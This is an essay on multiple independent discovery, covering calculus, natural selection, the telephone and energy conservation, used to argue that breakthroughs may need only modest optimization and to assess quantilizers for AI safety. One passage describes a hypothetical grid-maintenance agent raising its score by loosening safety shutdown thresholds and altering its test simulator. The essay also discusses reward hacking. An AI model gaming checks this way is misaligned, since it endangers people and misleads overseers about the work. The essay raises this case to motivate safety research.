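# Multiple independent discovery and normal science as evidence that breakthroughs follow ordinary steps

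## The argument and what it has to show

Many important discoveries have had more than one discoverer. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each designed a telephone. Sociologists of science use "multiple" for a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently, and "singleton" for one that, as far as the record shows, only one person or team has made.

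A singleton can become a multiple when the record changes. Many discoveries by the eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish were unknown after his death, and other people made them again, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1961) took such cases as evidence that the traits of an individual mind cannot explain a discovery, since several minds arrived at it. He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that singletons are the leftover cases that need a special explanation.

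Some people argue from this history that if several researchers could make the same breakthrough once the earlier steps were in place, breakthroughs may not depend on extraordinary leaps. A step here is an addition to knowledge or technique that a later discovery builds on. On this view, most steps would belong to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, research that solves puzzles inside an accepted framework.

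This conclusion has become relevant to AI safety. Some researchers hold that an AI system could do transformative work, such as curing a major disease, only by searching for extremely rare and high-scoring actions, and many of them consider that kind of search dangerous. If ordinary steps are enough for breakthroughs, developers might be able to limit the search and still get the breakthroughs.

### Why the strength of optimization matters

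The base distribution is the range of actions or ideas an ordinary person or system might produce when faced with a task, together with the probability of each. Optimization strength is how far a choice lies in the high-scoring tail of that distribution. Optimization is weak if the choice beats nine out of ten ordinary actions and very strong if it beats all but one in a billion. Far-tail optimization is the extreme case, choosing actions that score so high that the base distribution would almost never produce them.

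Bits of selection express the same quantity as a logarithm. Picking from the best fraction q of the base distribution takes log2(1/q) bits, so picking from the best half takes one bit, the best eighth three, and the best thousandth about ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a similar measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the total number of possible outcomes, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal.

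The number of bits depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. As Yudkowsky points out, even a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would fall far short of producing a play as good as Shakespeare's, so such a play represents much more than 40 bits relative to random letters. Relative to the plays that experienced dramatists write, the figure would be far smaller. The argument from history relies on this second kind of base distribution, namely what trained researchers would produce when they already know the earlier steps.

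Strength matters because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want. They instead give an AI system an approximate proxy, such as a test score or a model of human ratings. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. The agent earns a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. An agent acting at random would do little harm, because it could hardly get a code change accepted. A very capable agent could cut the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and could pass the tests by altering the simulator. This would raise its score while increasing the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

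A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the same effect in miniature. A system can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Probability under the base distribution | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, since A is better than B and also scores higher. Answer C gets the top score only because it has a lot of an irrelevant feature that raises the proxy score. A system that always chooses the top-scoring answer will choose C every time and average a quality of 0.4, whereas sampling from the base distribution would average about 0.74.

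Rare actions cause this trouble in practice too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that when a trained model does the scoring, strong optimization pushes the AI system toward outputs that were rare in the scoring model's training data. The damage depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, selecting on the measure does little harm. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scores, and pushing the score up makes the real result worse.

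A developer who knew where a proxy breaks down could stop optimizing before that point. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance, and they conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. Marklund and colleagues support the general idea of a limit with a theorem. They model an agent that is rewarded by its proxy score but penalized for straying from a base distribution of policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true goal. Under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure with which the agent does better than these uninformed policies, even if the proxy carries very little information about the true goal. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees some improvement but doesn't show how large it can be, and breakthroughs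 would require a large one.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The best-known proposal for limited optimization is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution of options instead of taking the single best one. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), suggests using human actions as the base distribution, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. The result is a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing a score. Setting q to 1 gives pure imitation, and the quantilizer approaches a pure maximizer as q shrinks toward zero.

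The three answers in the table illustrate this. When they are ranked by proxy score and q is one half, the top half of the base distribution consists of all of answer C's 2% and 48 of answer A's 49 percentage points. The quantilizer therefore gives answer A 96% of the time and answer C 4% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.4 for the maximizer and about 0.74 for plain sampling. The chance of the bad answer doubles from 2% to 4%, the most it can increase at this q. At a q of 0.02 the protection disappears, because answer C fills the whole top fraction and the quantilizer always gives it.

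Taylor's guarantee generalizes this doubling. Suppose actions have a nonnegative cost that the proxy leaves out. Then a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of drawing an action from the base distribution.

The proof takes only a few lines. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its hidden cost. The quantilizer discards every action outside the top fraction q. The surviving actions have a combined probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make the total come to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

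Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q, for every action a.

Multiply both sides by c(a), which preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the expected cost of the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution.

The proof holds whatever the hidden cost is and whichever actions carry it, so a developer can rely on the bound without knowing where the proxy fails. This is the main attraction of the idea. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee does better. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, a hidden cost concentrated on that action would break the bound. The best rule within this limit makes the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer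 does.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of actions. This takes log2(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection, and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If a person doing the job would cause a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000 actions, no matter how highly the proxy scores the disaster. If q is reduced to one in a million, or about 20 bits, the bound on the chance of disaster rises to 100% and no longer rules anything out.

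The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares quantilizing to drawing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The draw is very likely safe, but someone has to supply a mostly sound heap, and the paper leaves open where trustworthy distributions come from. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, since even a small multiple of a large expected harm is a large harm.

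### The objection that important tasks need more

The limit on disasters also applies to successes, because no outcome that depends on the choice of action can become more than 1/q times as likely. Suppose that only one in a billion of the plans medical researchers might propose would cure some disease. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Making success likely would require q to be around one in a billion, or 30 bits, and the guarantee would then permit a billion times the ordinary expected harm. Critics of quantilizers conclude that the method suits tasks people can already do fairly well, but fails on the tasks for which people most want advanced AI.

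Ryan Carey makes this trade-off more precise in *when to use quantilization*. If k is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, a developer who chooses q can count on the quantilizer's expected score minus k/q. Reducing q raises both the score and the amount subtracted. Going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001, for example, increases the possible loss from 100k to 1,000k, so it is worthwhile only if the expected score improves by more than 900k. Carey finds that quantilizing is the best choice when some actions are fairly common and substantially better than average. Where no such actions exist, imitating the base distribution is better.

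Carey therefore asks for tasks in which doing better than a human by some small factor 1/q is enough. He writes that "the jury is still out" on whether any pivotal task is like that, and calls for experiments. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is more pessimistic. It expects limited optimization to significantly reduce performance, because the limit restricts all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part, and it does not expect the method's benefits to justify that loss.

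The argument uses the history of discovery as evidence against this objection. If major advances consisted of steps that a fair number of competent people could take, research would contain the actions Carey is looking for, at least at the level of individual steps.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from history runs as follows:

1. Major discoveries are often multiples.
2. So they were within reach of many people, given the earlier steps.
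3. So each step needed only modest selection.
4. So a system limited to modest selection per step could do transformative work.

Each "so" marks an inference that could fail even if everything before it is true. The premises also change in scope, since premise 1 is about what discoveries *often* are and premise 3 is about *each* step. Suppose a breakthrough takes forty steps, of which 39 are easy and one needs 30 bits of selection. A system limited to 6.6 bits per step would almost certainly stall at the hard one. Discoveries could often be multiples even if a few steps were this hard, and those steps may be the ones that matter most.

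Premise 1 is a claim about frequency, so testing it starts with a standard for when two people have made the same discovery. Under a loose standard, almost any two related findings count as a multiple, while a strict one leaves few. Once they have chosen a standard, historians can estimate how common multiples are, provided they watch for retrospective selection, which means choosing cases because they later proved important. Famous discoveries attract priority disputes and biographers, so a second discoverer of a famous result is more likely to come to light. Historians also need to compare their counts with what chance would produce, since some multiples would occur even if discoveries arrived at random.

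The step from premise 1 to premise 2 depends on what would have happened if the original discoverers had not made the discovery. If two people make a discovery in the same decade, that suggests, but does not prove, that a third would have made it soon after. How soon depends on the discovery rate, the chance per year that someone makes a discovery nobody has yet made. At a rate of 20% a year, it would take about five years on average for someone else to make the discovery, and at 1% it would take about a century. Estimating this delay is therefore the most direct test of whether a breakthrough was within reach.

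A discovery within somebody's reach was not necessarily within many people's reach, because both discoverers might have been exceptional. This is the main gap between premises 2 and 3. As a rough illustration, if two out of 200 capable researchers make a discovery, that is one in 100, or about 6.6 bits of selection. If two out of two million make it, that is one in a million, or about 20 bits. The two cases would look the same in the historical record, so the number of discoverers alone cannot settle how much selection a step took. Evidence on how exceptional the discoverers were, compared with others who had the same training and faced the same problem, bears on premise 3. Tracing breakthroughs back to their component steps does too, because what looks like one enormous leap may turn out to be a long series of small ones.

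Premise 4 moves from human researchers to AI systems, and from single steps to whole projects. It can be tested in two ways. One is to calculate how much selection the steps of a breakthrough add up to, and whether the quantilizer's guarantee, which covers a single choice, stays useful over a long series of choices. The other is to look at what AI research systems produce when they generate many ordinary ideas and keep the better ones. History can provide evidence about whether such a system would be useful, but not about whether it would be safe. A system could take steps that human researchers would readily have taken and still be unsafe, if its base distribution contains harmful actions that human researchers would have avoided.

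## Deciding whether two people made the same discovery

The usual definitions of a multiple don't specify how closely two results must match. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes the discoveries only as "similar" and includes cases where the second came years after the first. Ione (1999), in the encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery*, uses the same word. So two historians could agree on every date and document in a case and still disagree about whether it was a multiple.

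Anyone judging whether two people made the same discovery has to check whether each reached the result without the other's help, whether the two results match, and what each had learned beforehand.

The best evidence of independence is a dated document. If a notebook proves that someone had the result before any contact with the other discoverer, later contact doesn't matter. Without such a document, whoever is judging has to rely on who could have seen what, and on signs of copying such as a shared mistake. Testimony is weaker evidence, even when it is honest, because people can forget where they read an idea, just as they can forget having had one. Merton collects cases of cryptomnesia, in which people mistake a forgotten idea for a new one. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for an experiment that proved nerve impulses travel by chemical means. A former student later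 reminded him that he had reported the basic idea 18 years before that night.

Judging whether two people made the same discovery requires a description of it specific enough to rule out some candidates. Many naturalists before Darwin would fit the description "species change over time," but almost none would fit a description of how natural selection works.

Two discoveries can count as a multiple even if the discoverers shared a background, since under the argument from history they should start from the same earlier steps. But the judge has to separate what anyone in the field could read from what only a few people had seen, such as a private letter. The more the two discoverers had in common at the start, the less each had to add, and the less we can learn from the multiple about anyone's ability to make a large leap.

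### Calculus

Calculus solves two old problems, finding the slope of a curve at a point and finding the area under it. Mathematicians had partial methods for both by the 1660s. In the 1630s, Pierre de Fermat found slopes by dividing the difference in a curve's height at two nearby points by the distance between them, then setting that distance to zero. Bonaventura Cavalieri treated an area as a collection of parallel lines, and John Wallis worked out the areas under a large family of curves. In 1670 Isaac Barrow, who taught mathematics at Cambridge while Newton was there, published a geometric theorem showing that finding an area reverses finding a slope. Mathematicians lacked a single procedure that worked on almost any curve and used this connection.

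Newton developed one between 1664 and 1666. He imagined x and y as quantities that grow over time, with speeds p and q. Take the curve y = x². In a tiny interval of time o, x grows by po and y grows by qo, so:

y + qo = (x + po)² = x² + 2xpo + p²o²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o gives q = 2xp + p²o. Newton then dropped the term that still contained o, which left q/p = 2x, the slope of the curve. To find areas he ran the procedure in reverse, and he turned difficult expressions into infinite series so he could handle them term by term. He wrote an account of the method in October 1666 and let a few mathematicians see *De Analysi*, a related paper from 1669. He did not publish a full treatise on it until 1704.

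Leibniz worked out his version in Paris between 1672 and 1676, starting from sequences of numbers. If you list the differences between neighbouring terms of a sequence and add them up, you get the last term minus the first. Leibniz applied this to a curve by treating its heights as a sequence with infinitely small gaps. For the same curve, he would write:

y + dy = (x + dx)² = x² + 2x dx + (dx)²

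If y = x², increasing x by dx gives dy = 2x dx + (dx)². Leibniz discarded (dx)² because it is negligible next to 2x dx, which left dy/dx = 2x. He treated an area as the sum of infinitely many thin strips, and in manuscripts of October 1675 he introduced the elongated S that mathematicians still use for this sum. He published his rules for slopes in 1684, in a paper whose title states that fractions and roots are no obstacle, and published a paper on areas in 1686.

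The two calculations correspond line by line, with Newton's po in place of Leibniz's dx. Both men had general rules and used the inverse relation between slopes and areas. But Newton thought of motion in time and treated an area primarily as a reversed slope calculation, while Leibniz thought of infinitely small differences and treated an area as a sum. Notation also made a practical difference, because mathematicians on the Continent, including the Bernoulli brothers and Leonhard Euler, adopted Leibniz's symbols and extended the subject faster than the British, who kept Newton's.

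The example of y = x² doesn't distinguish Newton or Leibniz from Fermat, because Fermat's method gives the same answer by nearly the same algebra. They differ from him only in their general rules and their systematic use of the inverse relation between slopes and areas. Anyone who described the discovery as "finding the slope of a curve by taking two nearby points" would have to date it to the 1630s.

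Whether Leibniz discovered calculus independently of Newton was bitterly disputed. In 1676 Newton sent Leibniz two letters through Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society. The second hid Newton's central idea in an anagram that gave Leibniz no useful hint. That October Leibniz visited London, where he read Newton's *De Analysi* and took notes. A Royal Society committee sided with Newton in 1712, but Newton was the society's president and secretly wrote much of its report. Historians now accept that Leibniz worked independently, mainly because his manuscripts from about a year before he read *De Analysi* already contain the core of his method. His London notes also concentrate on infinite series, the part of Newton's work he had not already matched.

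Newton and Leibniz knew much of the same published mathematics, including René Descartes's technique of describing curves by equations. Leibniz bought Isaac Barrow's book on his first visit to London, in 1673. Both men therefore started when slopes and areas could already be found for many curves. The remaining step was large, but smaller than the phrase "the invention of calculus" suggests.

### Natural selection

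The core of natural selection is a short chain of reasoning. Organisms produce more offspring than can survive. The offspring vary, some variations improve the chance of survival, and parents tend to pass them on. Over many generations, the better-suited forms replace the others, which can eventually produce new species.

Darwin had the main idea of natural selection by the autumn of 1838. He wrote a sketch of it in 1842 and a long essay in 1844, but published neither. Wallace reached the idea in early 1858 in the Malay Archipelago and sent Darwin an essay, which arrived in June. Darwin's friends Charles Lyell, a geologist, and Joseph Hooker, a botanist, then arranged a joint presentation at the Linnean Society in London on 1 July 1858. The society heard an extract from Darwin's 1844 essay, part of a letter he had written in 1857 to the American botanist Asa Gray, and Wallace's essay. Lyell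 and Hooker included the first two documents to show that Darwin had not taken the idea from Wallace.

Darwin himself thought his theory and Wallace's were the same. Merton quotes his letters to Lyell from the time, in which Darwin complained that it seemed hard to lose his "priority of many years' standing" and was ashamed of minding.

Wallace could not have read about Darwin's mechanism, because Darwin had not published it. He did know that Darwin was studying the question, because Darwin had told him in an 1857 letter. The more serious accusation, made by John Langdon Brooks, is that Wallace's work reached Darwin earlier than Darwin admitted, and that Darwin drew on it in explaining how species diverge. The historian of science John Hedley Brooke calls the race a "photo-finish" that Wallace almost won, and mentions that Brooks believes Wallace did win. Even if Brooks were right, Darwin's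 1844 essay would still show that he had the basic mechanism 14 years before Wallace's 1858 paper.

Few pairs of discoverers had as much specific material in common as Darwin and Wallace. Both credited Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, which argues that populations grow faster than their food supply, with giving them the first step in their argument. Both had read Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, which explains large changes in the Earth by small causes acting over long periods and also discusses how species compete for space. Both had travelled as naturalists and puzzled over the geographical distribution of species, such as why neighbouring islands have similar but distinct species. Wallace had even read Darwin's account of his voyage on the *Beagle*. By 1855 Wallace had published a paper arguing that every new species appears close in space and time to a related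 one, which pointed towards evolution but gave no mechanism.

Historians find differences between Darwin's and Wallace's theories. Darwin built his case on an analogy with breeders, who produce new varieties of pigeons or dogs by choosing which animals reproduce. Wallace's 1858 essay rejects domestic animals as a guide, because he thought the varieties people breed would die out or revert to the wild form in nature. Peter Bowler has argued that Wallace mainly had in mind competition between varieties, whereas Darwin stressed competition between individuals of the same species. Other historians find individual competition in Wallace's essay too, and he used the word "variety" loosely enough to support either reading. The two men later disagreed about mate choice and about whether natural selection could explain the human mind.

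None of these differences removes a step from the chain. Darwin and Wallace made the same discovery if the discovery is the mechanism, but not if it is the whole theory in *On the Origin of Species*, with its analogy to breeding and its many lines of evidence.

### The telephone

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone at the United States Patent Office, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor intended to apply for a patent later. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, uses the coincidence as evidence that inventors are seldom the only ones working on an invention. He points out that Bell had not yet got the telephone to work when he filed, and that the resulting Supreme Court case fills a volume of the court's reports.

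Both documents relied on the same principle, a current that rises and falls continuously in the same pattern as the sound wave. A telegraph key only switches a current on and off, which is enough for dots and dashes but loses most of the detail in a voice. Bell's main design generated the varying current with a piece of iron vibrating near an electromagnet. In Gray's design, the voice moved a diaphragm connected to a rod that dipped into a liquid. As the rod moved up and down, it changed the electrical resistance and therefore the current. Bell's application also mentioned varying the resistance, with a wire in a liquid as an example, and this passage became the centre of the dispute.

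Their work overlapped because telegraph companies wanted to send several messages along one wire, and both inventors were trying to do this by giving each message its own musical pitch. Sending several tones at once is not far from sending a voice. Other people had also tried to transmit sound. Philipp Reis, a German schoolteacher, demonstrated a device in 1861 that transmitted music and, poorly, some speech, although he designed it to work by making and breaking the circuit. Antonio Meucci, an Italian inventor living in New York, filed a patent caveat for a voice device in 1871 and let it lapse in 1874 because he could not pay to renew it.

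A patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, noticed that the two filings of 14 February overlapped and suspended Bell's application. Bell travelled to Washington and spoke to him, and the office granted the patent on 7 March. Three days later Bell transmitted an intelligible sentence for the first time, using a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's caveat. In 1886 Wilber swore in an affidavit that he had shown Bell the caveat and taken money from him. Bell denied it, and Wilber had sworn to a different story a few months earlier. But Bell had told Gray in an 1877 letter that he knew the caveat had something to do with a wire vibrating in water, so he had learned something about its contents. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888 by four to three.

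Judging the parts of the telephone separately can help. Bell was experimenting with continuously varying currents in the summer of 1875, well before Gray's caveat, so he very probably reached the general principle himself. It is much less certain that he came up with the liquid transmitter, which carried the first clear sentence, on his own. He did not need it for the telephones he later sold, which used electromagnets. The principle therefore looks like a multiple discovery, but the origin of Bell's liquid transmitter is still disputed.

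### Energy conservation

The law of conservation of energy holds that energy can change form, for example from motion into heat, but that the total never changes. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), Kuhn identified twelve men who contributed to it between about 1830 and 1850. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, sets out Kuhn's three groups:

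- Julius Robert Mayer, James Prescott Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz each announced a general principle, with quantitative applications, between 1842 and 1847.
- Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Adolphe Hirn each concluded that heat and work are interchangeable and calculated the rate of exchange, but did not state a general law.
- Carl Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig each described a single "force" that takes many forms and is never created or destroyed, but did so without the mathematics.

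The second group had numbers but not the general law, and the third had something like the law but no numbers. Kuhn concluded that this was nothing close to an ideal simultaneous discovery, in which people who know nothing of each other's work announce the same thing at the same time. He instead described a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces that would shortly make up the theory. The twelve seem to have made one discovery only because later readers already know the theory those pieces formed.

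The details support him. Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, remarks that even Mayer and Joule, whom historians usually call the true discoverers, can be said to have found the same thing only "with hindsight". Colding, a Danish engineer, began from a religious conviction that the forces of nature express God's essence and so cannot perish. He later counted thinking among the activities that consume these forces, and argued in 1856 that the supply of natural forces must shrink as intellectual life grows. His total stays constant only if it includes minds, so the part a physicist can measure declines, which a modern physicist would call a violation of energy conservation.

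Carnot is an even harder case. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, explain that his 1824 book on heat engines treated heat as a substance that passes through the engine undiminished, like water driving a mill. In his account, the engine produced work as heat moved from a hot body to a cold one. This contradicts energy conservation, which requires the engine to use up some of the heat. Carnot changed his mind in private notes, which are why Kuhn included him, but according to Kipnis the notes became public only in 1878.

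The strongest evidence that several of these men discovered the same thing is that they estimated the same physical quantity, the mechanical equivalent of heat. This is the amount of work that produces one unit of heat, and its modern value is about 4.19 joules per calorie. Joule let falling weights turn a paddle wheel in water and measured how much the water warmed. In 1845 he reported that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took 890 foot-pounds of work, which is about 4.8 joules per calorie. Colding measured the heat from friction and got about 3.7. Carnot's notes give a figure equal to about 3.6. These estimates are rough, but the third group has nothing comparable.

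Kuhn asked why so many people converged on these ideas in the same two decades and named three shared causes. The first was the availability of conversion processes. Experimenters had learned to turn electricity into magnetism, heat into electricity and magnetism into motion, and Grove demonstrated a chain of conversions in which light falling on a photographic plate moved a needle. The second was the concern with engines, since engineers wanted to know how much work they could get from a given amount of fuel. The third was *Naturphilosophie*, a German philosophical movement that regarded all natural powers as forms of a single underlying one.

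Historians have since revised this list. Bowler and Morus treat the interest in engines and in conversions as a single preoccupation with getting work out of nature efficiently. Kragh agrees with the historian Kenneth Caneva, who finds no compelling evidence that *Naturphilosophie* significantly influenced Mayer or Colding. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science meeting in July 2026, raises the number of pioneers to 20 and puts more weight on the spreading belief that heat is the motion of molecules. If heat is motion, physicists could apply an existing conservation principle from mechanics to it.

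The same paper weakens the case for independence. It reports that almost all of the pioneers were in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and that far more people knew Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 than historians had realized. Kuhn had written that Mayer, Joule and Colding worked in complete ignorance of one another. This can still be true of their earliest papers, and Kragh confirms that Colding did not know of Mayer or Joule when he submitted his first results to the Danish academy in 1843. Complete ignorance is less likely for the whole group over two decades.

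### Loose and strict standards

Kuhn's objection could be made to almost any multiple, since no two people have exactly the same thought. Merton's work suggests that one could reply by comparing the roles discoveries play in a science. Two discoveries are functionally equivalent if they can play the same role, even when their discoverers explain them differently. Merton's definition requires only similarity, and he was interested in whether a discovery becomes "a functional part of the science." Merton himself applies the phrase "functional equivalent" to people, arguing that one scientific genius is equivalent to a considerable number of other scientists of varying talent, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

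Functional equivalence works well for calculus, because mathematicians could find the same slopes and areas with either version, though one was slower to extend. It also works for the mechanism of natural selection. It is less helpful for energy conservation, because an engineer could not use Faraday's general belief that forces are indestructible to calculate how much heat a machine would produce. Kipnis provides some evidence of how useful these men's work was to others. He counted the names cited in 124 articles on heat and related subjects from 1845 to 1872. Joule appears in 74 of them, Mayer in 36, Helmholtz in 18, Colding and Liebig in four each, Grove in two and Faraday in one. Contemporaries who were using the new ideas did not treat all twelve men as sources of them. However, citations depend on language and reputation as well as content, and Colding's early papers appeared only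 in Danish.

The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983). He counted people as having made a discovery only if it was part of their central message, the main point they were making. A passing remark that contains the idea isn't enough, because the writer may not have seen its importance. His main example was John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, which explains how an economy can settle at a level of output that leaves many people unemployed. Some economists held that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and the Stockholm School, a group of Swedish economists, had found the theory independently. Patinkin rejected both claims, arguing that Kalecki's main subject was the investment cycle and the Swedes' was how prices and incomes change over time.

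The test is easy to apply to Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner with a claim to natural selection. In 1831 he described a natural process of selection in a book about growing timber for ships, mostly in its appendix. Darwin later acknowledged that Matthew had anticipated him, but the idea was not Matthew's central message, and it did not change how anyone did biology. The telephone is harder to judge. Bell called his patent "Improvement in Telegraphy", and only the last of its five claims mentions vocal sounds. Gray's caveat was entirely about transmitting the voice, yet in 1877 he told Bell that he did not claim to have invented the telephone, since he had only described it. Judging by the documents filed that day, the telephone was more central to Gray, but their later actions suggest it was more central to Bell.

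According to *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, Patinkin's test neglects the established sociology of knowledge by emphasizing the central message of a particular work.

The table applies a loose and a strict standard to the four cases. The loose standard requires only a similar result and no proof of copying. The strict standard requires good evidence of independence, a match on the core result, and a result central to each author's work.

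| Case | Loose standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Multiple, perhaps including Fermat and Barrow | Multiple: Newton and Leibniz |
| Natural selection | Multiple, including Matthew | Multiple for the mechanism: Darwin and Wallace |
| Telephone | Multiple, including Reis and Meucci | Undecided: Bell and Gray shared a principle, but Gray had built no working telephone and Bell may have seen part of his design |
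| Energy conservation | Multiple with 12 to 20 discoverers | Multiple with three discoverers at most: Mayer, Joule and, more doubtfully, Colding |

All four cases meet the loose standard. Two clearly meet the strict one, a third meets it for only a fraction of the people originally credited, and the fourth is undecided. These are among the most famous multiples in history, and historians have examined them more closely than nearly any others. The published lists of multiples contain many cases that nobody has examined this way, and some of them would probably fail.

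The right standard for the argument from history depends on the question being asked. Someone asking whether an idea was within reach should count Matthew, because he reached it. Someone asking whether the breakthrough would have happened anyway should be stricter, since an idea in an appendix to a book on timber would not have transformed biology without further work. Functional equivalence is the most useful test for this second question. If Bell had never lived, it would have mattered little whether Gray's telephone used a liquid or a magnet, as long as it transmitted speech.

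### Common errors

Hindsight makes results look more alike than they were. Modern readers know the law of energy conservation, so they see it in Colding's theology and Faraday's philosophy. Bowler and Morus note that the conserved quantity was called "energy" only late, and Kipnis found that the word was rare in articles of the period. Someone comparing two results can reduce this error by describing each in its author's own words, then asking which problems the author could have solved with it.

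Two discoveries can look independent even when both discoverers drew on the same source. *Kuhn Revisited* traces both Mayer's and Helmholtz's interest in the energy of living things to a confused argument by Liebig about a "vital force" in organisms. Neither copied the other, but their discoveries were connected because the same argument prompted both. If a hint reached only a few people, two discoveries by people who had it are weak evidence of what researchers without it would have found. Anyone judging independence should therefore list what the discoverers shared and ask how many of their colleagues had it too.

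Vague descriptions cause the most trouble because they can turn nearly any discovery into a multiple. Galton (1874), in *English Men of Science*, wrote that the idea of energy conservation has "unnumbered roots", which is true if any belief in the unity of nature counts as a root. Inventions have the same problem. Lemley cites a historian who names eight inventors of the steamboat. He also notes that James Watt contributed a particular version of the steam engine, not the concept, and that people in Africa and Asia used simple cotton gins thousands of years before Eli Whitney patented his. Many people invented machines that separate cotton from its seeds, though Whitney may have been the only one to invent his exact mechanism. A sufficiently detailed description causes the opposite problem, making every discovery a singleton. It is safest to fix the description before looking for a second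 discoverer and to include only the features that later work depended on.

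## Estimating how common multiples are

The first premise of the argument from history is that major discoveries are often multiples. For about a century, most of the evidence for this has come from lists of examples. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 in 1922. Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber had gathered 264 by 1961, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later worked with 1,434. The compilers searched histories of science and technology and earlier lists for discoveries that more than one person seemed to have made independently.

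Ogburn and Thomas argued that every generation has a similar supply of able people, so an invention becomes nearly inevitable once a culture contains its ingredients. Merton treated multiples as the normal case, and he based this on more than the count of known cases. He noted that scientists who find their result already in print usually stop work, so the record shows one discoverer where there were nearly two. He also noted that scientists hurry to publish, which suggests they expect competition. Simonton asked whether the spirit of the age, individual genius or chance best explained the pattern, and he gave chance a large role.

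These lists can't show how common multiples are, because their compilers did not record discoveries made only once. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases would be almost half of all discoveries if there had been 300 in total, but only about 0.15% if there had been 100,000, and a reader cannot tell which is closer to the truth. The growth from 148 cases to 1,434 doesn't help, since a longer search will always find more examples. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists prove only that several people can have the same idea.

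To estimate how common multiples are, a researcher has to choose a set of discoveries without regard to how many times each was made, then check whether each was made independently more than once. Several studies have done something close to this.

### Research projects

One approach is to ask scientists about all their work, including the parts nobody else duplicated. In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about being "anticipated," which scientists now call being scooped. According to Clancy, 63% said this had happened to them at least once, and 16% more than once.

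Those figures cover whole careers. The rate per project is easier to estimate from the 1.2% of respondents who had already been scooped on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average and the risk stays constant, rivals would finish first on about 2.5% of projects. This is roughly consistent with the career figure, since a scientist who runs 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. However, the same calculation predicts that more scientists would be scooped repeatedly than Hagstrom found.

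A survey depends on what people remember and on what they regard as the same result. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by using the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure before publishing it, and the archive keeps the deposit hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same structure in that time, it must have finished without seeing the first team's data.

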